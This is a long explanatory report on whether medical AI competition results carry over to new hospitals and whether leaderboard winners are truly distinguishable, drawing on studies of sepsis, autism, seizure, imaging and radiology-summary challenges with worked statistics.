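The two PhysioNet Challenges and PANDA differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate any one cause. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) helps because it tested the same model builders on several changes of source. The builders were four AI agents that write their own code and develop prediction models without human help. The researchers ran the agents themselves, so the benchmark isn't a shared task, but the agents never saw the test answers. Five of its 15 tasks use test patients from another hospital, cohort or period. The table gives the models' scores as a share of their scores on a version of the task without the change. Scores are scaled so that trivial predictions get 0 and perfect ones get 1.

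| Prediction and new data | Simple baseline model | Codex, one of the two best agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, new hospitals | 99% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Death from breast cancer, later period | 99% | 103% | 97–103% |
| Breast cancer recurrence or death, another cohort | 100% | 99% | 85–99% |
| Sepsis, new hospital | 52% | 52% | 41–63% |
| Sepsis, new hospital, 500 of its patients added to training | 65% | 67% | 34–67% |

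(The 34% and the 63% each come from a single valid run.)

The results in the first two rows are the most convincing because both versions of each task use the same test patients. In the intensive care task, for instance, the easier version adds about 11,000 stays from the test hospitals to the training data. If this doesn't raise the score, training only on data from other hospitals has barely lowered it. The Chagas results lack this comparison with a locally trained model.

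The sepsis figures, from the public data of the 2019 Challenge, are harder to interpret because the test sets differ. The models were trained on patients from one hospital system and tested on patients from the other, but the test set for the comparison without a change of source mixes both systems. Some of the fall may therefore reflect harder cases. The last two rows do share a test set, and adding 500 patients from the test hospital system to the 20,336 others raised the baseline's score from 0.199 to 0.248 and Codex's from 0.231 to 0.299. Such a large gain from 2.5% more data suggests that unfamiliarity with the hospital system caused a good part of the loss. The models may have learned local practices from the 500 patients or only used them to set a better cut-off.

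The top teams in the 2019 Challenge did equally well at Beth Israel Deaconess and Emory, but they had training data from both. In *Auto-MD-bench*, models trained on only one of the two hospitals lost about half their score at the other. The 2019 teams' equal scores may therefore reflect their training data rather than a similarity between the hospitals.

The two best agents used more sophisticated methods than the baseline models, which had fixed settings, but both groups kept about the same share of their scores at the new hospital. The agents still scored higher there, as they had on the original data.

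### Autism and the make-up of the test group

In 2018, Traut, Heuer and colleagues ran a challenge to recognise autism from brain scans, described in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (2022). They gave teams MRI data from 1,150 people, about half of them autistic, and ran the submitted code on a private set of 967 others. A combination of the ten best submissions reached an AUC of 0.80 on the private set. When they tested the combination after the challenge on a further collection from EU-AIMS, a European research project, its AUC fell to 0.721.

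On the private set, the best submission scored 0.799, and the organisers' own example model scored 0.790 once they switched it to a more detailed map of the brain. The fall of 0.08 from the change of source is almost nine times that difference of 0.009.

But scores did not fall on data from another new source, the Robert Debré Hospital in Paris, which used a weaker scanner than all the other centres. The median AUC was 0.809 on the Paris participants in the private set and 0.768 on the rest of that set. Traut and colleagues treat this hospital as unseen, but 56 of its 247 participants were also in the public collection that supplied the training data. Although the organisers removed these duplicates from the private set for their analysis, teams may still have trained on some scans from the hospital.

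Traut and colleagues speculate that IQ explains the lower score on EU-AIMS, since its participants had lower average IQs than those in the challenge. The proportion of women may also have contributed. In the private set, 32% of the people without autism were female, compared with 12% of the autistic people. The training data had a similar imbalance, so models could have learned to give males a higher risk. Using sex alone, ranking every male above every female would give an AUC of 0.60 on the private set but only 0.54 on EU-AIMS, where the shares were 35% and 27%. The organisers found that adding age and sex to the scans raised the AUC by only about 0.01, but this doesn't rule out an effect of sex, because a model can partly infer a person's sex from the scans.

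The score of 0.80 may also be partly due to overlap in centres, since most people in the private set came from centres that had supplied training data. Ubaida and colleagues' autism study used the same public collection but held out one whole centre at a time. Their graph network had an AUC of 0.648, and a simpler method had 0.679. They trained on fewer people and did not have the ten winning models, so the gap between 0.68 and 0.80 does not isolate the effect of familiar centres.

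### Self-chosen tests against an independent one

The largest gaps between expected and actual scores come from a 2025 competition to detect epileptic seizures, but they don't measure a fall from one source to another. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, collected 28 working algorithms and ran them on private recordings from an epilepsy hospital in Denmark. The recordings contain 4,360 hours of brain electrical activity (EEG) from 65 patients, in which three specialists had marked 398 seizures. Developers could train on any data they liked. The organisers scored the results with SzCORE, a set of rules that counts a detection as correct if it overlaps a marked seizure, with some tolerance before and after.

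The best algorithm had an F1 of 32%. It found 37% of the seizures and raised 1.3 false alarms a day. At the other extreme, one algorithm found 99% but raised 290 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes. Most developers had reported far better results of their own:

| Algorithm | F1 reported by its developers (%) | F1 in the competition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 80–90 | 3 |
| NE Illusion 1 (three versions) | 82 | 0–3 |
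| Random Forest | 80 | 5 |
| STORM | 76 | 2 |
| S4Seizure (three versions) | 62–70 | 22–27 |
| eventNet | 22–52 | 14 |
| zhu-transformer | 11–51 | 19 |

Each pair of figures compares a score on data the developers chose, often a held-out part of the dataset they trained on, with a score on an independent test. The difference between the columns therefore combines the effects of a new hospital, a different type of recording and any upward bias in the original score. For zhu-transformer, the developers reported a wide range of scores on different data, and the Danish result was within that range.

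The type of recording probably explains a large part of the difference. The Danish patients had about 2.2 seizures a day. On their recordings, an algorithm that found 60% of seizures and raised 20 false alarms a day would have a precision of 6% and an F1 of 11%. Many public datasets consist of stretches selected around seizures. If such a dataset had 12 seizures per day of recording, the same algorithm would have a precision of 26% and an F1 of 37%.

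Dan and colleagues tested this by running the open-source algorithms on other collections. On Siena, an Italian collection of selected recordings, eventNet scored 53% and zhu-transformer 48%, compared with 14% and 19% on the Danish data. Neither had trained on Siena, so both collections were out-of-domain, but their scores on the two differed widely. On long, continuous recordings from Leuven in Belgium, most algorithms scored about as they had in Denmark; the winner, for example, had an F1 of 36%. SeizUnet was an exception, with 32% in Leuven and 11% in Denmark, perhaps because it had trained on another dataset from Leuven.

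The top five algorithms all scored zero on the same 15 patients, 23% of the group, which lowered the averages considerably. Over the other 50 patients, the winner's F1 would be about 42%. Dan and colleagues suspect that these 15 patients' seizures produce EEG patterns that none of the algorithms had learned. Short seizures were also harder to find. Seizures detected by fewer than a quarter of the algorithms had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those detected by more than three quarters. Unlike in the sepsis Challenge, the algorithms mostly raised different false alarms. Of these alarms, 91% were each raised by fewer than a quarter of the algorithms.

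The organisers point out that the Danish data included children and patients who could move about with portable recorders, which makes the signal messier than in most public datasets. The task may also be inherently hard. Dan and colleagues cite an F1 of 44% for a commercial program on a similar dataset, under slightly more lenient scoring.

### The results side by side

A percentage fall can mislead when a useless model would score above zero. In the Chagas task the median went from 0.279 to 0.100, a fall of 64%, but random ranking already gives 0.05. The table below therefore shows how much of the score above that of a useless model remained on the new source:

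share kept = (new score − useless score) / (old score − useless score).

A useless model would score 0.05 on the Chagas task, 0.5 on AUC, and 0 on κ and utility. *Auto-MD-bench* already uses a scale of this kind.

| Task | Old score | Score on new source | Share kept | What changed, besides the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care (*Auto-MD-bench*, Codex) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% | Little that affected the score |
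| Prostate biopsies (PANDA), United States | 0.931 | 0.862 | 93% | Scanners, mix of grades |
| Prostate biopsies (PANDA), new Swedish laboratory | 0.931 | 0.868 | 93% | Laboratory and scanner |
| Chagas disease, SaMi-Trop 3 (median) | 0.279 | 0.236 | 81% | ECG machines and routines |
| Autism, EU-AIMS | 0.80 | 0.721 | 74% | IQ, share of women |
| Sepsis (*Auto-MD-bench*, Codex) | 0.44 | 0.231 | 52% | Data collection habits, probably |
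| Chagas disease, ELSA-Brasil (median) | 0.279 | 0.100 | 22% | ECG machines and routines, fewer symptoms |
| Sepsis (PhysioNet 2019, winner) | 0.433 | −0.123 | none | Data collection habits |
| Seizures (SzCORE, winner) | no comparable score | 0.32 | unknown | Type of recording, choice of test |

The old scores for PANDA and the 2019 Challenge are in-domain, and the one for autism is mostly in-domain. Those for the Chagas task come from a source that was already new to the models, so they may already be lower than in-domain scores would have been.

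### What separates large falls from small ones

How far scores fall seems to depend less on the method than on the data sources and the task. In *Auto-MD-bench*, simple models and the best agents kept similar shares of their scores on data from a new source. In the 2019 Challenge, very different programs made the same errors at the third hospital system. The Chagas winner's score fell from 0.468 on the REDS-II test data to 0.125 on ELSA-Brasil, about as steep a drop as the median team's.

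Fixed cut-offs account for some of the large falls. They probably caused many of the false sepsis alarms, and Bulten and colleagues blame them for part of PANDA's loss of specificity. That loss shows up less in κ, because calling a benign biopsy grade 1 is only a one-step error. But cut-offs can't be the whole explanation, because the Chagas score also fell sharply on ELSA-Brasil, and it always uses the 5% of cases a model ranks highest, whatever their risk values.

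The Chagas results suggest that the severity of disease matters. The models, metric and prevalence were the same throughout, and both SaMi-Trop 3 and ELSA-Brasil used new machines. Only ELSA-Brasil also included many more people without symptoms, and scores fell four times as much on it as on SaMi-Trop 3. But its machines may also have differed more from the earlier ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symptoms. A better test would be to score the models separately on infected people with normal ECGs and those with abnormal ECGs.

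Scores may also fall more when the data depend on how a hospital works. Death means the same thing at every hospital, and PANDA's expert panels graded biopsies consistently across continents. In the sepsis data, the measurements and the date of onset depend on what doctors order. This would explain why sepsis models lost so much more than models that predict death in intensive care. But the sepsis tasks also used a metric that depends on a cut-off, while the intensive care task used AUC. If the 2019 entries' AUCs were nearly as high at the third hospital system as at the other two, the cut-offs would be the main cause of the larger fall.

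Training on more hospitals probably helps, but the number of hospitals alone doesn't predict the result. Models trained on data from dozens of hospitals predicted death just as well at new ones. PANDA's algorithms trained on images from only two centres and did well, while the 2019 sepsis programs trained on data from two hospital systems and did badly. The autism models trained on data from more than 20 centres and still lost a quarter of their score above chance.

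None of these explanations is well established. The table has only eight usable comparisons, two of which draw on the same sepsis data, and the tasks differ in disease, metric and training data. RadSum23 adds a large fall, n2c2/UW 2022 a fall of uncertain size, and CXR-LT 2026 an apparent rise, but each has its own complications. Organisers also choose outside sources for particular reasons or use whatever is available, so the falls they report are not a random sample of what a model would meet at other hospitals. The evidence shows that falls vary greatly between tasks, and even between two new sources for the same task, but it is too limited to predict how large the next one will be.

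## Is first place distinguishable from second?

Even with test cases from the same hospitals, the second-placed team might have won if the organiser had drawn different cases, used a slightly different metric or combined the scores in another way. A lead is informative only if it is large compared with the changes in score that these choices would cause.

### Comparing two entries case by case

When a score is an average over n cases, its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case scores. If two entries each summarise 1,000 reports, and each entry's report scores have a standard deviation of 35 points out of 100, then each average has a standard error of 35/√1,000, or 1.11 points. If the two entries had been scored on different reports, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(1.11² + 1.11²), or 1.57 points.

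In a shared task, though, all entries face the same cases, and a report that is hard for one entry is usually hard for the others. This shared difficulty cancels out if we subtract one entry's score from the other's on every report and then average the differences. Their standard deviation, s_d, follows from

s_d² = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B,

where ρ is the correlation between the two entries' scores. With a correlation of 0.75, s_d is about 25 points and the standard error of the gap is 0.78, half the earlier figure. Two entries that score 43 and 41 would then be 2.6 standard errors apart, although their separate 95% intervals (40.8 to 45.2 and 38.8 to 43.2) overlap. Overlapping intervals therefore don't prove that two entries are indistinguishable.

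AUC and some versions of F1 are not averages over cases, so this formula doesn't apply to them. A paired bootstrap makes the same comparison for any metric:

1. Keep each test case together with both entries' answers to it.
2. Draw n cases at random from the n test cases, putting each one back after drawing it. Some cases will appear several times, and about 37% not at all.
3. Score both entries on this draw and subtract one score from the other.
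4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form a confidence interval for the gap, and the share above zero is the share of draws in which the leader stayed ahead.

If several cases come from the same patient, the organiser should draw whole patients in step 2, because the cases are not independent.

The bootstrap also works for a whole leaderboard if the organiser ranks all the entries again on every draw. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two invented competitions, each with five algorithms and 50 test cases. In the first, each algorithm's worst score was at least as good as the next algorithm's best. In the second, all the scores came from the same distribution, so any difference between algorithms was due to chance. Both competitions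 produced the same final ranking, but under the bootstrap the first ranking stayed the same on every draw, while the second changed widely.

Near the top, real leaderboards can look more like the second competition. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a contest outside medicine, on detecting false statements by models that describe images. The organisers drew 25,000 bootstrap samples and reported a probability between 0.32 and 0.45 for each neighbouring pair among the best English entries. The paper defines this as the chance that the higher entry beats the lower one, but an entry that leads on the full test set should normally stay ahead in more than half of the draws, so the figures are more likely to be the chance that the pair swaps places. Either way, the order of these neighbours was not much more certain than chance.

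### The lead in RadSum23

The winner of RadSum23 led by 0.34 points on the 1,000 hidden reports, and Kim and colleagues give no standard error for this lead. To estimate one, we have to assume how much the score difference between the top two entries varies from report to report. The table uses a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess. Measuring it would require both teams' summaries.

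| Test set | Leader | Lead | Reports | Standard error | Lead in standard errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden (Stanford) | KU-DMIS-MSRA | 0.34 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.43 | −1.2 to 1.9 |
| Public (MIMIC-CXR) | UTSA-NLP | 0.88 | 1,624 | 0.62 | 1.42 | −0.3 to 2.1 |

If the two entries were equally good, a gap at least as large as the hidden-set gap would appear in about two thirds of test sets of that size. For the public set, the figure is about 16%.

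The conclusion about the hidden set doesn't depend much on the guessed standard deviation. The hidden-set lead would reach two standard errors only if the standard deviation were about 5.5 points or less, which would require two separately built systems to score nearly the same on almost every report. The public lead is less clear, since it would reach two standard errors with any standard deviation below about 18 points. With a standard deviation of 25, an organiser would need about 21,000 reports to confirm a lead of 0.34.

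The winner, KU-DMIS-MSRA, also led on the hidden set on three of the four metrics that did not count towards the ranking. Its lead was 2.3 points on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and almost 3 points on F1-CheXbert, which compares the findings mentioned in the two texts. UTSA-NLP led by 0.4 on ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording. Kim and colleagues write that their model "significantly outperformed" the runner-up on BLEU and F1-CheXbert, but they report no significance test. These leads may well be real, but they aren't independent evidence for the winner, because all five metrics score the same summaries of the same reports.

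Even if the lead were real, it wouldn't show that the winner's underlying models were better. The winning entry combined the outputs of several models and then corrected some summaries that disagreed with a separate classification of the findings. On the public set, Kim and colleagues found that combining models added 2.0 points and the correction added another 0.8. Both gains are larger than the lead on the hidden set.

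### Metrics, annotators and single test cases

The winner can change for reasons other than chance in the choice of cases. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, examined 150 competitions with 549 tasks and recalculated the rankings for 56 tasks from 2015, all of which required algorithms to outline a structure such as an organ or a tumour.

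The usual metric for such tasks is the Dice score, twice the area shared by the algorithm's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. The Hausdorff distance, also common, is the greatest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. One stray pixel can greatly increase it, so some organisers use a variant that ignores the most distant 5% of points. In one task, switching to this variant moved an algorithm from tenth and last place to first.

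Maier-Hein and colleagues also drew 1,000 bootstrap samples per task. The winner stayed first in 21% of tasks when they ranked by Dice, in 11% with the Hausdorff distance and in 9% with its variant. These low figures may partly reflect what seems to be a strict criterion, since a winner that lost a handful of the 1,000 draws would apparently count as unstable. With Dice, 15% of the losing teams in the median task came first in at least 1% of the draws. Tasks had seven or eight losing teams on average, so the winner typically had about one serious rival. The test sets were also much smaller than RadSum23's, with a median of 20 cases across all 549 tasks. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could each have won if a single test case had been removed.

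The evidence on annotators is thinner, because only four of the tasks had reference outlines from more than one person. These tasks allowed 13 comparisons between annotators, ten of them from a single task with five annotators. Changing the annotator changed the ranking in 15% of the comparisons with Dice, and in 46% and 62% with the two distance metrics. These figures count any change in the ranking, even if the winner stayed the same.

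### Mean score against mean rank

Organisers also have to combine the scores from many cases into one ranking. They can average each entry's scores and rank the averages, or rank the entries on every case and average the ranks. In the following invented example with two entries and five cases, the two methods disagree:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
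| Entry A | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| Entry B | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.8 |

Entry B wins on mean score because it never fails badly. Entry A wins on mean rank because it is slightly better on four cases out of five, and mean rank does not reflect how badly it fails on the fifth. Ranking by median score would also put A first. B is probably the better choice if nobody checks the outlines, but a doctor who would notice and redo the failed one might prefer A.

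Results from FOMO25, a 2025 competition in analysing brain MRI scans, show that ranks don't reflect how far apart teams' scores are. According to *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ranked each team on three problems and averaged the ranks. In the track with restricted training data, the best team at outlining tumours had a Dice score of 0.261 and finished 1.5 ranks above a team with 0.181. Near the bottom, a team with 0.006 also finished 1.5 ranks above one with 0.003, although neither had found much of any tumour. The team with 0.003 came ninth of ten overall, even though it had the highest AUC for recognising stroke damage, 0.789 against the overall winner's 0.782.

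*How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization* (Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) applied 12 ranking methods to 45 of the 2015 tasks. Each method used one of the three metrics, averaged before or after ranking, with either the mean or the median. In 93% of the tasks, at least one method produced a different winner. An organiser who chose the method after seeing the results could therefore usually have prevented a rival from winning. But most of this instability comes from switching between overlap and distance metrics, which measure different qualities of an outline. When Reinke and colleagues kept the Dice score and changed only how they combined the cases, the winner stayed the same under every variation in 67% of the tasks.

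Using several metrics doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because if two of them measure nearly the same thing, that quality counts twice. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* cites an analysis of 138 competitions in which the organisers of three had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric in their rankings.

### Leaving out the worst cases

In the invented example, entry A could win on mean score by submitting nothing for case 5 if the organiser ignores missing results. A's average would rise to 0.90, while B's would stay at 0.84.

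Reinke and colleagues used 50 tasks from 2015 to test whether an algorithm could win if its worst results were left out. For one algorithm at a time, they deleted every result with a Dice score below 0.5 and ranked the algorithms again. A quarter of the 396 losing algorithms would have come first. In 8% of the tasks, any algorithm could have won this way. Deleting only the worst 5% of results would still have put 11% of the losing algorithms first.

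The simulation makes cheating somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because it used the correct answers to find the failures. Reinke and colleagues argue that a team could have spotted outlines this poor by eye, which is reasonable for large organs but less certain for small or faint lesions. The 0.5 threshold also removed a median of 25% of the cases, which an organiser would probably notice, so the 5% version is more realistic.

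Of the 445 algorithms, 17% had missing results, on average for 16% of the cases. A program may simply crash on an unusual scan, but if the crashes happen on hard cases, they distort the ranking in the same way as deliberately leaving those cases out. Only a third of the tasks held between 2007 and 2016 at MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing, penalised missing results. Organisers can remove the advantage by giving every missing case the worst possible score.

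### Rebuilding the entries

A bootstrap keeps the entries fixed and varies only the cases. In *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible*, Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein (2023) did the opposite for ROBUST-MIS 2019, a competition to outline surgical instruments in images from operations. They reimplemented and retrained all seven entries from the teams' written descriptions, then scored them on the hardest part of the original test set.

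The competition ranked entries separately on accuracy and robustness. The accuracy ranking was based on how many rivals an entry beat in a statistical test. The robustness ranking was based on each entry's 5th-percentile score across the images, so an entry that failed completely on more than 5% of them scored zero. Entries with equal results shared a rank.

| Team | Accuracy rank, original | Accuracy rank, rebuilt | Robustness rank, original | Robustness rank, rebuilt |
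|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| A2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| A4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| A7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The winners for both accuracy and robustness changed when the entries were rebuilt. Kendall's τ between the original and rebuilt rankings was 0.59 for accuracy and 0.40 for robustness. This measure compares the number of pairs in the same order with the number in reverse order, and ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

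Reimplementing the same methods changed the original accuracy ranking, even though resampling the test images had barely affected it. Across 1,000 bootstrap samples, the average τ with the full ranking was 1.00 after rounding.

The original winners may still have deserved to win, because Reinke and colleagues had to guess many details of the methods and couldn't even identify one team's basic type of network. Only A2's rebuilt entry scored about the same as its original, and it came first in both new rankings. On robustness, its score went from 0.26 to 0.28, while that of the original winner, A5, fell from 0.31 to 0.04. A team's place on the rebuilt leaderboard may therefore depend on how well it described its method. Random variation in training probably contributed too, but the study didn't separate the two causes, and it covers only one competition. Still, it shows that a reader who builds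 the winning method from its description may not get the best program.

### How common are narrow margins?

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, compared winning margins with noise in eight Kaggle competitions on medical images. They defined the margin as the gap between the winner and the entry at the edge of the top 10%, and the noise as the spread in how much entries' scores changed between the public and private test sets. In five competitions, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia and bleeding in the skull, the noise was larger than the margin. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, entries had overfitted to the public set by more than the margin. The margin was larger than the noise in only two competitions, one on COVID-19 and one on outlining nerves.

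The comparison is rough. The spread probably overstates the uncertainty in the final ranking, because a change between two test sets includes the noise of both and some teams may have overfitted more than others. But the winner's lead over the runner-up can't be larger than its lead over the top 10% mark, and is usually much smaller, so first and second place would be harder to separate than these figures suggest.

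The same problem affects papers that compare a new method with older ones outside a leaderboard. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) analysed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023. Over 80% claimed their new method was the best, but only 13% of the papers on classifying images and 10% of those on outlining structures supported the claim with a significance test. The median improvement was 0.01 for both kinds of paper, and the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for outlining.

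An invented example shows why 500 images are too few to tell two close models apart. Suppose a new model is right on 85% of images and the old one on 84%. If both are right on 79.5%, the new model alone is right on 5.5% and the old one alone on 4.5%, a lead of five images out of 500. Because the models differ on 10% of images, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.10/500), or 0.014, so the lead is only 0.7 standard errors. With no prior reason to favour either model, the chance that the new one is no better is about 24%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, it would be about 2%.

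Christodoulou and colleagues calculated this chance for the published papers. It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the outlining papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the outlining papers. They didn't have the models' answers to individual images, so they used other datasets to estimate how often two models agree. The overall conclusion was the same when they used higher or lower estimates.

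A claim with a 30% chance of being false is still more likely true than not, so the study shows that many claims lack support, not that most are wrong. The calculation also gives the new method an even chance at the outset, which may be too generous if researchers tried several versions and reported the best, or if journals mostly publish successes.

Readers can seldom check whether first place is distinguishable from second. An earlier survey of medical imaging papers, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), found only one paper (0.5%) that reported a confidence interval. Reporting was little better in competitions, where Maier-Hein and colleagues found information about statistical tests for 6% of their 549 tasks.

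### What a noisy order can still separate

A ranking can separate good entries from poor ones even if it is unreliable between neighbours. In RadSum23, if the standard error of 0.79 applies to every pair of teams on the hidden set, the runner-up was 3.6 standard errors ahead of third place. Third was 2.0 ahead of fourth, fourth was 8.0 ahead of fifth, and the next two gaps were 5.9 and 4.4. The last two teams were only 0.8 apart.

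Eight teams make 28 pairs, so a few gaps of two standard errors could arise by chance. A cautious threshold for all 28 pairs is about 3.1 standard errors. By that standard, the 1,000 reports in the hidden set separate the eight teams into five groups: the first two, the next two, aimi, iuteam1 and the last two. A hospital that wanted good summaries of Stanford reports would lose little by choosing the wrong one of the top two, because their scores on this metric are so close. The exact order matters more for prizes and for papers that attribute the win to the winner's design.

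Some winners are clearly ahead of the runner-up. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) describes MARIO, a competition on tracking an eye disease in retinal scans. The organisers calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole patients. On the main test set, the winner scored 0.491 (0.474 to 0.507) and the runner-up 0.453 (0.439 to 0.468). The intervals from third place to eleventh overlapped substantially. Overlap alone is weak evidence that these teams were equal, but paired tests on the first of MARIO's two tasks also found few clear differences between third place and ninth. A lack of significant differences may only mean that there were too few test cases, as Wiesenfarth and colleagues point out, and MARIO's main test set came from just 34 patients.

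A team can also hold a secure first place and still perform poorly. MARIO's overall score gave 65% of its weight to predicting how the disease would change over the next three months. No team exceeded the winner's quadratically weighted kappa of 0.193 on these predictions, where 0 means agreement with the actual outcomes was no better than chance.

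## Does a result on one outside dataset carry over to the next?

A hospital reading a leaderboard wants to know how the entries would do on its own patients, who are in none of the test sets. An outside test set helps if entries that do well on it also tend to do well at other hospitals, with roughly the same scores. It is easier to check whether the ranking holds than whether the scores do, because several shared tasks have scored the same entries on data from more than one source.

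### Seven student teams and an unseen source

In a course at the Technical University of Darmstadt, seven teams of graduate students competed to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ECGs. Rohr, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring novel algorithms for atrial fibrillation detection by driving graduate level education*, describe the course and give every team's F1 on three sets of recordings:

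- Set B came from the same public collection as the 6,000 training recordings.
- Set C came from a different public database.
- Set D came from a Czech company and had 1,000 recordings from Holter monitors, portable devices that patients wear during their daily activities.

Teams could receive up to five scores on sets B and C while they worked. The final ranking was based only on set D, which was private.

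| Final place | Set B (rank) | Set C (rank) | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 (3) | 0.977 (2) | 0.911 |
| 2 | 0.939 (4) | 0.963 (3) | 0.906 |
| 3 | 1.000 (1) | 0.949 (4) | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.935 (5) | 0.914 (7) | 0.867 |
| 5 | 0.779 (7) | 0.938 (5) | 0.803 |
| 6 | 0.894 (6) | 0.989 (1) | 0.725 |
| 7 | 0.993 (2) | 0.935 (6) | 0.554 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, it is

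ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of entries and d is the difference between an entry's two ranks. The last-placed team, for example, was second on set B, so its d is 5 and it adds 25 to the sum. Over all seven teams, the squared differences add up to 42 between sets B and D and to 38 between sets C and D. The correlations are therefore 1 − 252/336 = 0.25 and 1 − 228/336 = 0.32.

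The correlation between sets C and D is more relevant here because both came from outside the training source (unless a team trained on the database behind set C). The team with the best score on set C came sixth on set D, so a reader who had seen only the set C results would have picked one of the worst entries for the Czech recordings in set D. The scores on set B are less trustworthy because its answers were public, and Rohr and colleagues attribute the best of these scores to overfitting.

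With only seven teams, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.32 runs from −0.57 to 0.87, so the two rankings could be unrelated or closely related. Removing one team can also change a correlation a lot. Without the team that came sixth, the correlation between sets C and D would be 0.83, and without the team that came last, the correlation between B and D would be 0.77. The table shows that large reversals can happen, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

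### Ten finalists on Chinese and American scans

COVID-19-20 was a much larger competition, which 98 teams finished. The task was to outline lung damage from COVID-19 on CT scans. Roth, Xu and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Rapid Artificial Intelligence Solutions in a Pandemic*. The 199 training scans and the 50 feedback scans came from a Chinese collection. The test set had 23 more scans from that collection (the "seen" source) and 23 from an American one (the "unseen" source).

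The organisers ranked the entries separately on each of the two sources with three metrics: the Dice score, a variant that compares only the surfaces of the outlines, and the error in the total volume of damage. They based each of the six rankings on significance tests between pairs of entries and checked it with 1,000 bootstrap samples. An entry's final place depended on its average rank over the six. The winner averaged 2.6 and the runner-up 6.0, so the winner did well on both sources.

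The ten best entries all did worse on the American scans, averaging a Dice score of 0.573, compared with 0.726 on the Chinese scans. Their order also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.14 between the two sources. The entry with the highest Dice score on the Chinese scans was sixth of the ten on the American scans, and the entry that was ninth on the Chinese scans moved up to fourth.

This figure probably overstates how much the change of source disrupted the ranking. On the Chinese scans, the ten entries' mean Dice scores were all within 0.024 of one another, while the standard error of each mean was about 0.04. Even with a paired comparison, 23 scans are too few to rank ten such similar entries, so their order might also have changed on another set of Chinese scans.

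The way the ten finalists were chosen also lowers the correlation. They had the best combined results on the two sources out of 98 entries, so an entry that did only moderately well on one source needed an excellent result on the other. This kind of selection can make the correlation among finalists weak or even negative, even if it is strong across all entries.

The winner may also have seen some of the American scans before the test. It was the only finalist to use extra data, which were unlabelled COVID-19 scans from the public archive that held both test collections. The fifth-placed team tried the same idea but reported dropping it because some of its extra scans were also in the test data.

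### Why weak entries make a ranking look stable

The 2022 Fetal Brain Tissue Annotation (FeTA) challenge published ranks for all 17 entries. The task was to outline seven kinds of tissue in MRI scans of fetal brains, and the training scans came from hospitals in Zurich and Vienna. The hidden test set had 40 scans from each of these hospitals and 40 from each of two others, in Lausanne and San Francisco, that had supplied no training data.

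*Multi-Center Fetal Brain Tissue Annotation (FeTA) Challenge 2022 Results* (Payette, Steger and colleagues, 2024) lists in-domain and out-of-domain ranks for each entry. The correlation calculated from those ranks is 0.73, but only about 0.35 among the ten best entries overall. Much of the agreement came from the weak entries, since the same three took the bottom three places in both rankings. The in-domain winner, NVAUTO, came joint fourth on data from the new hospitals. FMRSK ranked first on that data but joint ninth in-domain.

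The next table compares these competitions. It includes RadSum23 because the swap between its top two teams was one of only three changes in order, all between teams ranked next to each other.

| Task | Sources compared | Entries | Rank correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19-20 | Chinese and American scans | Top 10 of 98 | 0.14 | −0.54 to 0.71 |
| Atrial fibrillation | Sets B and D | 7 | 0.25 | −0.62 to 0.84 |
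| Atrial fibrillation | Sets C and D | 7 | 0.32 | −0.57 to 0.87 |
| FeTA 2022 | Training hospitals and new hospitals | Top 10 of 17 | 0.35 | −0.36 to 0.80 |
| FeTA 2022 | Training hospitals and new hospitals | 17 | 0.73 | 0.38 to 0.90 |
| RadSum23 | Boston and Stanford reports | 7 | 0.89 | 0.43 to 0.98 |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the entries as independent and many teams used the same software. Even so, only the two highest correlations are clearly above zero, and both come from tasks whose entries varied widely in quality. RadSum23's public scores, for example, ranged from 37 to 52. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't mean a reader can trust the order of the top entries.

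Whether a result carries over also depends on the metric. In the 2019 sepsis Challenge, entries ranked by AUC came in almost the same order at the third hospital system as at the other two, but when they were ranked by utility, their order at the third was unrelated to their order at the other two.

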